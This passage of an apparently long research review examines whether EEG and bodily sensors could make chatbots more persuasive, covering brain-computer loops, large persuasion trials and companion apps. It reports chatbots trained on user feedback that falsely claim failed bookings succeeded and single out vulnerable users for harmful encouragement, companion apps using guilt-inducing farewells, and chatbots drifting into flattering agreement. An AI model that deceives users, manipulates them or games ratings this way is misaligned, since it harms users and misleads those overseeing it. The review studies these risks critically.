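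| Improving mood | Ratings from 10 people | Average rating of how pleasant the pictures felt rose from 0.45 to 0.60 |

The simulated brain was a network that predicts EEG from a picture, much as Meta's TRIBE predicts fMRI from a film. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.33 with real EEG, while a conservative estimate of the best possible score with such noisy recordings was about 0.39. But a search can collect thousands of responses from a simulation, without the fatigue, boredom and blinking that occur with people. Good results in simulation are therefore little more than a reason to try the method on people.

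In the live test, each person studied a picture for a minute and then looked at candidate pictures for five seconds each. The software used their EEG to choose the next candidates, and their ratings served only to check the results. The ratings rose, which is some evidence that the loop worked. But the reported results include no comparison group whose pictures were chosen without EEG, so it's hard to say how much of the rise the brain signal caused. Li and colleagues also excluded four of the ten people from the correlation between EEG scores and ratings because of poor recordings, without reporting a numerical threshold. To run in real time, the software filtered the EEG but skipped the slower methods for removing eye and muscle activity, so some of the useful signal may have come from the eyes.

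The emotion test sounds most like influence, but it didn't use EEG. People rated each picture from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the software used those ratings to find pictures they would rate higher. This raised the average rating by 0.15. A website could do the same by asking visitors to click a rating. The test shows that this kind of search can improve how people say they feel, but it provides no evidence that brain signals can guide the search.

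Li and colleagues also point out that quite different pictures can evoke similar EEG signals. A system could therefore reach its target response with a picture that means something else to the viewer. This risk would be worse for a persuader than for a vision scientist, because two messages that evoke similar EEG signals might have opposite effects on what someone buys.

### Satisfied or not

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that includes a language model. It is intended for people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who may know exactly what they want but be unable to say it. The system generates an image from a written request and uses the viewer's EEG to estimate whether they are satisfied. If the estimate is below 50%, a language model that can also process images critiques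 the picture and rewrites the request, and the image generator tries again, up to five times.

The EEG signal can at best show that the user is unhappy with a result, not what is wrong with it. If someone asks for seven ice cubes and three coins but gets six ice cubes, the language model has to spot the missing ice cube by itself.

To train the decoder, ten healthy people each judged 130 images as satisfying or not. The best decoder, a pretrained network, was right 80.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A simpler traditional method reached 77.9%. Two choices probably made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. First, each participant rated every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues discarded trials where the ratings disagreed, reasoning that an undecided person doesn't produce a clear signal. That is reasonable for checking whether a signal exists, but undecided people are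 often the ones a persuader most wants to read. Second, the decoder used EEG from the two seconds or so before each person pressed a button to answer. A passive version would have no button press, so it would need another way to find the moment of judgement.

The accuracy applies to decoders calibrated for each person. Zhang and colleagues say that performance without personal calibration is still limited, but they give no figure for it.

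In the test of the full loop, five people judged the results from seven image generators. Their satisfaction rose between the first image and the final one with every generator, but some of that improvement may come from trying again. A fairer comparison would also include a loop that rewrote the request just as often without using the EEG.

A rough calculation can show how much the EEG might have contributed. Let *s* be the chance that any one image satisfies the viewer and *a* the accuracy of the decoder. If rewriting the request doesn't improve the images at all, and each new image is an independent draw, the share of accepted images that are really satisfying is

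s·a / ( s·a + (1 − s)(1 − a) )

With the GPT-4o image generator, s was 0.65 for the first image. If a is 0.81, choosing when to stop could lift satisfaction from 65% to about 88%, even if the language model's advice were useless. The last two columns of the table give the same calculation for four of the generators, allowing for the limit of five rounds. The final column replaces the EEG with a button that is always right.

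| Image generator | First image | After the EEG loop | Calculated, EEG selection only | Calculated, button only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33% | 65% | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 71% | 95% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% | 99.8% |

The calculation is generous to the decoder, since an image generator fails at some requests every time and another draw won't help. Even so, the EEG plausibly helped with three of the four generators. With Stable Diffusion XL, the rewriting must have helped too. The last column matters more for persuasion. An EEG signal that is right four times in five could be very valuable for a person who can't press a button, but a thumbs-down icon works better for everyone else.

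### A tutor that measured engagement

The tutor that Baradari and colleagues built, called NeuroChat, is the system here that most resembles an ordinary chatbot. It runs in a web browser with a consumer headband, and its users type questions and read the answers. Before starting, each user spends two minutes relaxing and two minutes on a word game. The lowest and highest engagement scores from these become the ends of a personal scale:

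E_norm = (E − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

The software rescales each score to the person's own range, so if their scores run from 0.4 to 0.8, a reading of 0.7 becomes 0.75. It averages over the last 15 seconds so that the score reflects the person's response to the answer they have just read. When they begin to type, the software freezes the score, because typing disturbs the signal. It then adds the score to their message without showing it to them.

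Baradari and colleagues recruited 30 people and analysed data from 24. Each spent 20 minutes learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* and 20 minutes on the Taiping Rebellion, one topic with NeuroChat and the other with an ordinary GPT chatbot. They didn't know that either chatbot would adapt to their brain signals. Engagement on the EEG measure was about 0.22 standard deviations higher with NeuroChat (p = 0.029) after adjusting for session order. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.19 (p = 0.063), so the result depends somewhat on the analysis.

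Learning did not rise with engagement. Participants scored 61.0% on the quiz after using NeuroChat and 60.7% after the ordinary chatbot, and their essays were about equally good. A single short session may not be enough for a difference to appear. High engagement can also mean that someone is confused or overloaded. Baradari and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which those who were struggling had the highest engagement scores.

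It isn't clear that the brain signal caused even the rise in engagement. NeuroChat and the ordinary chatbot had different instructions. NeuroChat was instructed to vary its style and to use questions, analogies and examples, and 14 of the 24 participants described it as more lifelike, creative and engaging. They might have felt the same about a chatbot with those instructions and no headband. Researchers could test this with a sham control, in which a comparison group uses the same chatbot with fake scores, such as scores recorded from somebody else.

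In *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026), participants wearing virtual-reality headsets learned to locate objects in a display that imitates what a visual implant provides. After each trial, some received feedback tied to their EEG engagement index and others received sham feedback. Both groups became more accurate, but the real feedback did no better than the sham on accuracy, speed, workload or the engagement index itself. Without the sham group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the EEG feedback. The sample was small, and the system gave people feedback on their performance instead of rewriting content for them, so this isn't a direct test of NeuroChat.

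What people know about a system can also affect how much they like it. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) compared flight training that adjusted its difficulty to military student pilots' mental workload with a fixed sequence that got steadily harder. The pilots preferred the adaptive version, but they said so after being briefed on it, so they may have liked the idea of software that responds to their brains as much as the training itself.

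In early versions of NeuroChat, the researchers asked the language model to optimise for engagement, and it often became overly casual and upbeat. They fixed this by telling the model to treat the score as a sign of mental effort. The early behaviour is more suggestive for persuasion than NeuroChat's main result, because a company building an engagement loop (a closed loop designed to keep people using a product) might have been happy with the cheerful version. But the sessions had a fixed length, so they can't show whether people would have chosen to stay longer.

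### Expecting a statement is not agreeing with it

A persuasive chatbot would benefit most from a signal of agreement. For *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), researchers at the Brandenburg University of Technology and Zander's company, Zander Labs, looked for one in EEG recordings. They trained decoders offline, after the recording, to find out whether a live system would have a signal to respond to.

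The researchers selected 13 students whose questionnaires showed egalitarian views on race, gender and sexuality. The students watched short news videos and read 160 comments, one word at a time. The last word of each comment determined which side it took. For example, after a video about the treatment of women in Iran, one comment was that women there deserve more independence. The students pressed a key to say whether they agreed. In a separate task, they read true statements and false ones, such as that a baby cat is called a puppy.

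| What the decoder had to distinguish | Average accuracy in calibration (chance is about 50%) |
|---|---|
| A morally charged word from a neutral one | 78% |
| A false statement from a true one | 66% |
| A moral view the reader shared from one they rejected | About chance |

For agreement, the decoder did significantly better than chance on only one of the 13 people, or two after the researchers removed signals that didn't come from the brain. An earlier analysis of other recordings also failed to distinguish the two reactions based on single words. With so few people, the study could have missed a weak signal, but a signal that weak would be of little use to a chatbot.

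The 78% may also be too high. The morally charged words came at the ends of sentences, just after a cross had appeared on the screen, while the neutral words came earlier, so the decoder could have been partly detecting the end of a sentence. Even if the figure is right, the decoder's output resembles a measure of arousal without valence. A chatbot could use it to learn that immigration is a sensitive subject for someone, but not which side they are on.

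The signal that guided the cursor reflects whether an event was expected, so it would be a poor substitute for a measure of agreement. A voter can fully expect a familiar slogan from a politician they dislike and still reject it. A chatbot that treated a lack of surprise as agreement would wrongly classify that voter as persuaded.

### From finding a preference to changing one

In all of these loops that worked, the person's goal stays fixed and the system adjusts its output to fit it. The cursor moves towards the corner the participant is watching, and the generated face becomes more like the kind the participant is looking for. A persuader instead wants to bring the person's goal closer to the persuader's own.

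A loop of the first kind would be bad at changing opinions if used without modification. Suppose a chatbot is meant to win support for a new road and adapts to signals of satisfaction. A resident who opposes the road will respond badly to arguments for it and well to complaints about traffic noise, so the chatbot will drift towards the complaints and end up agreeing with the resident. This flattery might keep the resident talking for longer, but it won't win support for the road.

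The designer could prevent the drift by allowing only messages that support the road and using the signal to choose among them. The chatbot would then look for the argument that the resident resists least. This design is feasible, and the loops above suggest that the search could work if the signal were good enough. But the argument that meets the least resistance may not be the most persuasive. In the anti-smoking study described earlier, the campaign that smokers rated lowest was followed by the largest rise in calls for help.

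A conversation also gives the system far fewer chances to learn. The face generator had about 240 responses for each category, all concerning one fixed goal. NeuroChat takes one reading per message, so someone who writes every 40 seconds would supply about 30 in a 20-minute session. Arguments also can't be repeated like faces, because hearing one changes how a person hears the next. A chatbot that people talk to every day could collect more data, but what it learned one day might no longer apply a few days later.

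To test persuasion directly, researchers would need to have a chatbot argue for a position its users reject, and randomly assign those users to one of three versions. The first would receive the user's live EEG, the second someone else's recorded EEG, and the third only the user's words and voice. Measuring attitudes before the conversation, right after it and some weeks later would show whether the brain signal made the chatbot more persuasive. None of these experiments included such a test. The study of the chatbot with hidden heart and pupil sensors comes closer, but it used no brain signals.

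The test would also have to be much larger than anything in this field so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need roughly 15.7 / *d*² people in each group. That means about 390 people per group for a difference of 0.2 and about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. The live experiments with brain signals described here typically involved 10 to 30 people, which is enough to show that a cursor reaches its target corner but far too few to detect a modest change in what people believe.

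## Persuasion trials without sensors: how much tailoring and emotional timing add

Chatbots can already change people's minds using only what a person writes, so adding a brain signal would be worthwhile only if it made them more persuasive. Large randomised trials have measured how persuasive these chatbots are, and some have tested how much more persuasive they become when given more information about the person.

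### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

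The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the person. The table lists how many points each change added.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open-source chatbots) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
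| Picking each reply in the same way (commercial chatbots) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the chatbot's instructions included the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The other two methods also used nine demographic and political details. One used all this information to train the chatbot, and the other used it to help choose the chatbot's replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the chatbot's effect without personalisation, and no method added more than 1 point. V in the earlier value formula therefore appears to be small for information of this kind.

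The amount of information the chatbot supplied mattered more. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true, and the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

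The method of picking replies is already a kind of closed loop, though its only input is text. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, used the dialogue so far to pick the reply it predicted would change the person's mind the most. With commercial chatbots, this added only 0.6 points. Some of that gain may have come from replies that would have worked better on anyone, so adapting to the individual may have added less.

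A newer set of trials also suggests that AI's main advantage is the quantity of information it provides. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching.

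This matters for headsets because a chatbot that speaks aloud can't deliver 300 words in an instant. It might lose some of its advantage over people, and choosing the right few words could then matter more.

### Trials of tailored arguments

The result most often cited in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a person without the details.

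That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance. The gain from tailoring alone is the ratio of the two:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The odds were about 49% higher with the details, a gain the original article reported as statistically significant. But in September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (p = 0.07), so the trial is compatible with either a large benefit from tailoring or none.

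Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They asked GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819 participants). Some people read a generic argument, some read one tailored to their traits and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation. Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the tailored argument did no better than the generic one. The researchers say their study could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, but not a much smaller one.

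In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

That last result suggests that tailoring messages with an unreliable decoder could backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-matched appeal is 1 point more effective than a generic one and a badly matched appeal is 2 points less effective. Tailoring then helps only if the system reads people correctly more than two thirds of the time. The best decoder in the LibEER benchmark correctly identified valence in new people on DEAP only 58% of the time, so under these assumptions a chatbot using it would do better to send everyone the generic appeal.

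The one available meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), compared AI with human persuaders rather than isolating the effect of tailoring. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between the two (g = 0.02, on a scale similar to Cohen's d). Only one of its 12 effect sizes involved personalisation, and that one came from the GPT-4 debates. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, before the trials in which AI beat expert debaters.

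### Why the findings differ

The results of the political trials conflict less than they appear to. If the true benefit of tailoring is about half a point, only a trial with tens of thousands of people could reliably detect it. Argyle and colleagues' trial would probably have missed it, and the debate trial, with about 150 people in each of its GPT-4 groups, could have produced almost any estimate.

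Tailoring also makes a bigger difference when the comparison is a weak generic message than when it is one already full of relevant facts. In the debate trial, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing an argument that suited the opponent may have mattered more than it did for the chatbots in the largest trial, some of which made over 25 factual claims in a conversation.

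The studies also measure different outcomes. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found an advantage for messages matched to people's psychological profiles, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. Some of the outcomes were participants' ratings of how persuasive a message was, which can differ from how much it changes their views. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, measured which advertisements people preferred. When the advertisements matched viewers' personalities, people preferred the AI-written and human-written versions about equally often. When the advertisements used general techniques such as appeals to authority, people chose the AI's version 59% of the time. Both advertisement comparisons were between AI and human writers, so neither shows how much matching itself adds.

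In a conversation, a chatbot that knows someone's views may also start to agree with them. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people discuss controversial topics, some with a personalised chatbot. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbots shifted substantially towards the views of the people they were talking to. Personalisation increased both shifts. The imagined chatbot that was meant to win support for a new road drifted in a similar way, and ended up agreeing with the road's opponents.

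People may also resist a system that seems to know too much. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed. One of the personalised chatbots relied on memories of earlier conversations and had none on the first day, so the instructions to personalise, rather than the personal information, may have caused the reluctance. A chatbot that used a brain signal without mentioning it might avoid this reaction.

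### Emotional appeals and real actions

All the political trials above measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address. A short conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, with 14,779 people across the two.

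The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions. Giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how to act increased them by 21.2. The effect of an emotional strategy on signatures fell between those two, so arousing emotion was not especially effective at getting people to act.

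The most effective instructions, which added 23.7 points, let the chatbot choose among all the other strategies as the conversation went on. This is close to tailoring to a person's state without a sensor, because the chatbot could respond to whatever the person had just written. These instructions beat the best single strategy by 2.5 points. Some of that lead may have come from combining several techniques rather than adapting to the person, so the trial doesn't isolate the value of adapting.

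Emotional language can also change how people feel about a chatbot without changing what they do. Wei and colleagues cite two studies of conversations about charitable giving in which emotional wording and the chatbot's personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. A system that used a sensor to maximise warmth might therefore achieve it without raising more money.

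### Answering a goodbye

Companion apps, which provide an AI friend or partner, offer a clearer example of emotional timing. Most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what the apps do when a user tries to leave.

They first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections of real chats. The share rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half among the most engaged users. The company can therefore often tell from a farewell when its most engaged users are about to leave.

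The researchers then tested six popular apps with 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o played the users, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had taken that day. Some described the companion physically holding the user back.

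In four preregistered experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The starting number may be small, because people who have just said goodbye normally have little left to write. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The replies also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that measured only session length could be driving away its customers.

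An EEG engagement score might mislead a company in the same way, since typing an angry reply to a clingy chatbot also takes attention and effort.

The apps can time their actions by recognising a phrase such as "I should go", which requires no brain sensor. A sensor could help in the large majority of conversations, which contain no goodbye, perhaps by detecting fading attention before the user closes the app. But slower typing and shorter replies may reveal much the same thing.

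The experiments also don't show how much timing contributes, because they compare different replies to a goodbye rather than the same reply at different moments. A hint about a secret selfie might keep people talking just as well in the middle of a conversation. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would have to keep the message the same and randomise when people receive it.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

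A guilt-inducing farewell could be deliberately designed, but it could also emerge from training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users.

In their procedure, a chatbot talks to many users, who give some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. Training then uses these ratings as the reward, and the cycle repeats with the updated chatbot. No step refers to manipulation, and the chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 3, had already been through safety training.

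Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done. Sometimes it instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.

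In another experiment, only a small minority of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. Their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can favour this. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs up from 60% of all users. Suppose also that harmful encouragement gets one from 90% of vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, but from only 10% of the others.

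| What the chatbot does | Replies with a thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 60% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 60.6% |

The last policy scores highest, so training will tend towards it if the chatbot can tell the users apart. Yet overall approval rises by only 0.6 points, too little for a company to notice anything wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' chatbots. Extra safety training did little to prevent it. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

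An engagement loop can arise in the same way. Suppose a company trains its companion app to maximise the number of messages people send. Among thousands of replies to a goodbye, a few will happen to sound hurt or mysterious, and more users will answer those. Training will make such replies more common, even if no employee wrote or wanted them. The audit of companion apps can't show whether the manipulative farewells arose this way or were designed deliberately.

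These training experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the rules for what pleased those users. The results are therefore good evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but not of how often it does so in real products. They also show that a chatbot can identify susceptible users from text alone.

### From lasting traits to passing states

Most of the tailoring trials used facts that stay the same for months or years, such as age, education and party. The written reasons in the largest trial were more immediate, but they described what a person thought about an issue, not whether they were tired, tense or curious during the conversation. The small gains from tailoring to lasting traits therefore don't rule out larger gains from tailoring to a person's state in the moment. Argyle and colleagues say that some hard-to-obtain information might make tailoring more effective.

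States could matter more than traits. A 40-year-old voter has the same age and party all day but may be willing to listen in the morning and not in the evening. The trait trials didn't test whether choosing the right moment helps.

On the other hand, susceptibility may be fairly stable. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss one topic with an AI once a week for four weeks. People's convictions stayed mostly steady. Those who reported changing their minds more tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard. The study relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed. If it is right, a persuader might gain more from finding susceptible people, whom a short questionnaire could identify, than from waiting for the right mood.

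The trial proposed earlier, in which only some people's chatbots would receive their live EEG, would have to be very large if state tailoring adds as little as trait tailoring does. Suppose that people's shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. The roughly 390 people per group calculated earlier would be enough to detect a gain of 4 points, but detecting a gain of 0.43 points, the average for personalisation in the largest trial, would take about 34,000 per group. Online surveys can reach that scale, but experiments that fit every participant with an EEG cap almost certainly can't. Heart rate and pupil size are easier to record, so experiments with those signals can at least look for a 4-point gain.

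## Experiments in persuasion guided by bodily signals

The study of the chatbot with hidden heart and pupil sensors is the closest so far to a direct test of state tailoring. Wei and colleagues, at Adelaide University, recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40. Each person rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as education, the cost of living and AI ethics, and chose four topics on which they had a clear position. They discussed each topic for six to eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side.

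The software passed the headset's readings to the chatbot in two of the four conversations (sensing on) and withheld them in the other two (sensing off). Participants had one conversation of each kind before the experimenter told them that the chatbot could receive their readings, and one of each kind afterward. They wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell by sight or feel which version they were talking to.

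### Ratings and opinions

When the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with sensing off, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The order of the two versions was not evenly balanced across participants, but adjusting for this lowered the estimated difference only to 1.34.

Participants could give high ratings without changing their minds. One called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but kept an opinion that was already very strong. Wei and colleagues therefore also compared people's agreement with each statement before and after the conversation. They left out three conversations in which the participant started exactly at the midpoint of the scale, because neither direction counted as moving towards the chatbot's position.

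| Change in opinion | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the chatbot | 25 conversations | 12 conversations |
| None | 16 | 28 |
| Away from the chatbot | 6 | 6 |

Over these 93 conversations, before and after disclosure, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing on than with it off (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). The odds that an opinion moved towards that position at all were 3.2 times as high with sensing on.

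The estimate is surprisingly large. A shift of 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas personalisation added only 0.43 points on such a scale in the largest trial without sensors. A person's passing state may matter far more than their lasting traits, or the estimate may be too high, since small studies tend to overstate effects. The lower end of the interval corresponds to only about 1 point out of 100. Participants also gave their second rating straight after each conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

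### Two changes at once

Turning sensing off removed the heart and pupil data, but it also removed the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. Either change could explain the results.

A pilot study explored how the data and the instructions work together. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each recorded with a raised heart rate and the emotion the person reported feeling. GPT-4 Turbo answered the remarks under four conditions. Four researchers then judged whether each answer adapted to the person's emotion, without knowing which condition had produced it.

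| | Told to use the signals | Not told to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Given the signals | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| Not given the signals | 15.1% | 7.1% |

Data alone had no visible benefit, and the instruction alone had a small one. If the combined effect had been the sum of the two, the chatbot with both would have seemed to adapt about 11% of the time instead of 99.6%.

The judges looked for signs of adaptation and did not assess whether the chatbot had read the person correctly, so they might have given the same verdict if the numbers had come from somebody else. A chatbot that receives a few numbers can treat almost any of them as a sign of tension and answer soothingly, while one told to use signals it hasn't received has little to respond to.

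The chatbot may also have received little useful information from these readings. For each turn, the software sent it the standard deviation of the person's heart rate and of the width of each pupil, along with their resting averages. A standard deviation measures how much a reading varied but not in which direction. A steady rise from 70 to 80 beats a minute gives the same standard deviation as a steady fall from 80 to 70, so the chatbot couldn't distinguish someone becoming agitated from someone calming down. Some of the variation may not have come from emotion. Participants answered aloud, and speaking affects the heartbeat. A flashing red light signalled the 50-second limit for each reply, and pupils respond to light.

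### Fewer questions

The two versions also argued differently. With sensing off, an average of 92% of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 68% with sensing on. Conversations ran six or seven turns and were about 0.8 turns shorter with sensing on. Reply length did not differ reliably.

In one conversation with sensing off, the chatbot's whole reply was two rhetorical questions about whether AI-made art deserves equal value. In another, with sensing on, it stated flatly that AI tools weaken students' critical thinking and gave a reason. The chatbot used both styles in both conditions, but it made statements more often with sensing on.

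This could matter a great deal when each reply is limited to two sentences, because a chatbot that uses one for a question has only one left for its argument. The largest trial without sensors found that chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive. If the same applies here, a company could get much of the benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask fewer questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that the style may explain the higher ratings, but they didn't test this.

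The chatbot did not seem to work by improving people's mood. Participants reported slightly more negative feelings with sensing on, and their ratings of positive feeling, valence and arousal did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that the chatbot detected when people were upset and calmed them down, although questionnaires after a conversation could miss brief changes in mood.

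### After people were told

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The advantage of sensing in persuasiveness ratings then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.78, which includes zero).

One explanation comes from the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory in consumer research that people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic. A participant who knows that the chatbot is reading their bodily signals may see even a good argument as a trick.

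But everybody heard the news at the same point, so its effect can't be separated from that of having already had two conversations. Adjusted for sensing, the average ratings for the four conversations were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. This looks more like a sudden drop after the second conversation than growing boredom, so disclosure is a plausible but unproven cause. The low ratings could also have hidden a difference between the two versions, since a scale that starts at 1 leaves little room below 2.

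People's opinions, however, moved towards the chatbot's about as much after disclosure as before, and Wei and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of sensing on opinions had changed. They cite similar results for labels on AI-generated social media posts, which changed what people believed about the posts but had little effect on how they engaged with them.

If a better experiment confirmed this, telling people about sensors would lower their opinion of the chatbot without protecting their other opinions from its influence. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants about the sensors before the first conversation and the other half only at the end. They would also need many more than 24 participants, because a study that small could easily miss a moderate protective effect.

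One of the conversations after disclosure had sensing off, so the participant wrongly believed that the chatbot was reading their body. This resembles a placebo, but it doesn't show why the sensing helped, because it varies what the participant believes while the chatbot still has neither data nor instructions.

### A test with fake signals

The missing comparison is a sham control, in which the chatbot receives another person's readings. The EEG trial proposed earlier included one, along with a version with live signals and a version with no signals. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the trial needs a fourth version to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of having numbers to interpret.

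The plain version would have no signals and no instruction to infer a state. The instructed version would have to infer the state from the person's words alone. The sham version would have the same instruction and another person's readings, and the live version would have the participant's own. The total effect then splits into three parts:

live − plain = (live − sham) + (sham − instructed) + (instructed − plain)

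Only the first part, live minus sham, measures the value of knowing this person's state. The second is the effect of giving the chatbot plausible numbers, true or not, and the third is the effect of the extra instruction. Wei and colleagues measured only the sum of the three.

The table shows two invented sets of average ratings that would both fit their result.

| Version of the chatbot | If the real readings matter | If any readings will do |
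|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sham | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Live | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the first case, the live version beats the sham by 1.2 points, so sensors would make this chatbot much more persuasive. In the second, the real readings add only 0.1 points, so a company could get nearly the same effect with made-up readings.

The sham readings should come from another participant at the same stage of a conversation, because random numbers might include a resting heart rate of 40 followed by one of 150, which the chatbot could treat differently from real data. A stricter version would replay the person's own readings from a different turn. The chatbot would then have data on how that person's body generally behaves but not on how it reacted to the latest argument, which is what a closed loop is supposed to use. Neither the participant nor the experimenter should know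 which version is running, and the researchers should assign topics at random to avoid giving some versions easier ones.

A fifth version could have no sensors but be told to make statements and avoid questions. If it did as well as the live version, style would probably explain the live version's results.

Such an experiment would be affordable. When every participant tries all the versions, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is roughly

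n ≈ 7.85 / d²

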